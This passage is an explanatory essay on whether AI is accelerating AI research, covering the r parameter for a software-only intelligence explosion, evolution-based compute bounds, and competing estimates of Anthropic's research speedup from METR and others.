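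These methods also affect forecasts of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through the problem with numbers that he invented for illustration. Many forecasts depend on a quantity called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

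In a simple version of the loop, one doubling of research effort produces r doublings of efficiency. The more efficient AI then does more research, which produces r² more doublings, then r³, and so on. If r is 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which never exceeds one doubling. If r is above 1, each round produces more doublings than the one before.

Davidson's example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of a network process each token. If the design saves about 10% of training compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25, a researcher who measures the gain after years of growing compute budgets will count the full fourfold gain as algorithmic progress. During a software-only explosion the budgets would not grow, so the gain would be smaller and r would be lower than the measurement implies.

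He then asks how large the error is likely to be. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the measured gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, the company should measure the gain from the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained with the 2026 methods on that budget, the gain is 2.5 times.

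Davidson concludes that the correction is small, because he guesses that companies measure progress every few months and compute grows little in between. This is reasonable, but a small correction can still matter when r is close to 1. If research inputs grew by 2.7 times a year, the example's numbers would give an r of 1.2 before the correction and 0.92 after it, changing the forecast from an explosion to a fizzle. Outsiders can't tell whether the real r is above or below 1, and Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would show it.

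### Evolution as an upper limit

Some researchers have used evolution to set an upper bound on the compute needed to develop human-level intelligence by trial and error. They argue that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so repeating that process on computers should be enough to produce it again, and engineers with better methods should need less compute.

In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed the equivalent of about 10^41 FLOP. Spread over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, this is roughly 3 × 10^24 operations a second across all animals alive at an average moment. She gave only 10% weight to the possibility that developers would need that much compute.

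*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines a gap in this argument. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. If intelligence evolves on only one Earth-like planet in a thousand, a developer who reran evolution would need a thousand attempts on average, or 10^44 FLOP. If the odds are one in 10^20, the upper limit on compute is too high to be useful.

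Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that this selection effect can't explain. Crows and octopuses are also clever, and their ancestors split from ours long before any of the three lineages had much of a brain. Observers would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so the fact that intelligence evolved more than once suggests that at least the earlier steps towards it aren't extremely improbable. This is weaker evidence about the last step to human abilities, which happened only once. They conclude that the objection loses some or all of its force, depending on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

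Anthropic's models have since made Cotra's upper bound, the roughly 10^41 FLOP she estimated for evolution, look far higher than training requires. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 10^15 times less compute. Even with a generous allowance of a hundred times the final run for all the experiments behind it, the gap is 10^13. Present models don't match people at everything, so the comparison doesn't show how much compute human-level intelligence requires. But they can do many things that evolution needed the full 10^41 FLOP to produce, which is unsurprising given the advantage of following the gradient over random mutation.

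### Can AI make the search cheaper?

AI systems now do some of the work of experimenting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI's success rate on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. This lowers the labour cost of each trial. It doesn't directly reduce the compute, because a test run takes the same number of operations whether a person or an AI starts it.

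Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR giving his own opinion, uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt for how the two inputs combine:

speed of research ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

| Labour | Compute for research | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | unchanged | 2 times |
| unchanged | 3 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | unchanged | 3.5 times |
| 10 times | 3 times | 5.8 times |

According to this formula, a company whose researchers worked 3.5 times as fast could keep its old pace of progress with about a fifth of the compute. The researchers might manage this by choosing experiments more carefully, designing smaller ones or learning more from each result. In the formula, thinking can replace experiments without limit, but a method that works only at large scale still needs a large test.

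Kwa starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, the researcher's output is multiplied by √8, or 2.8, and research as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. The weakest assumption is that a line of code accomplishes as much as it used to. Kwa's very uncertain guess is that the same work now takes almost twice as many lines, which would make researchers only about twice as productive as before.

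After an eleven-week examination inside Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

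The public evidence alone is weaker than that suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at released models could still see a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment without being able to check it.

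Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if overall progress has doubled, researchers' work must have sped up by much more. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and the runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates that they improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Better methods depend on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, which is 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 times because the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more work. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

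Her calculation attributes the extra progress to labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's objection is about the compute used to test ideas. He estimates that counting the growth in this compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling both labour and research compute makes research three times as fast, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

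If Tadepalli is right, AI has reduced the human time each discovery takes, while spending on compute has risen. Faster researchers generate more ideas worth testing, and people still have to check some of the work. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

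Naam (2026) made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, before METR's assessment appeared. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that returns diminish sharply, ideas get harder to find, and keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. In the simple loop above, where the threshold is 1, his estimate would put r at 0.1 to 0.2. One doubling of research effort would then set off further improvements that raised efficiency by a total of 8 to 19% before the process stopped.

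Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's findings count against that, though not necessarily against his estimate of the feedback. AI can double the pace of research once, by doing work that people used to do, without each improvement leading to a larger one. To measure the feedback, a company would have to hold its compute for experiments constant and see whether its research kept speeding up. Anthropic has instead increased its total compute spending about fourfold a year.
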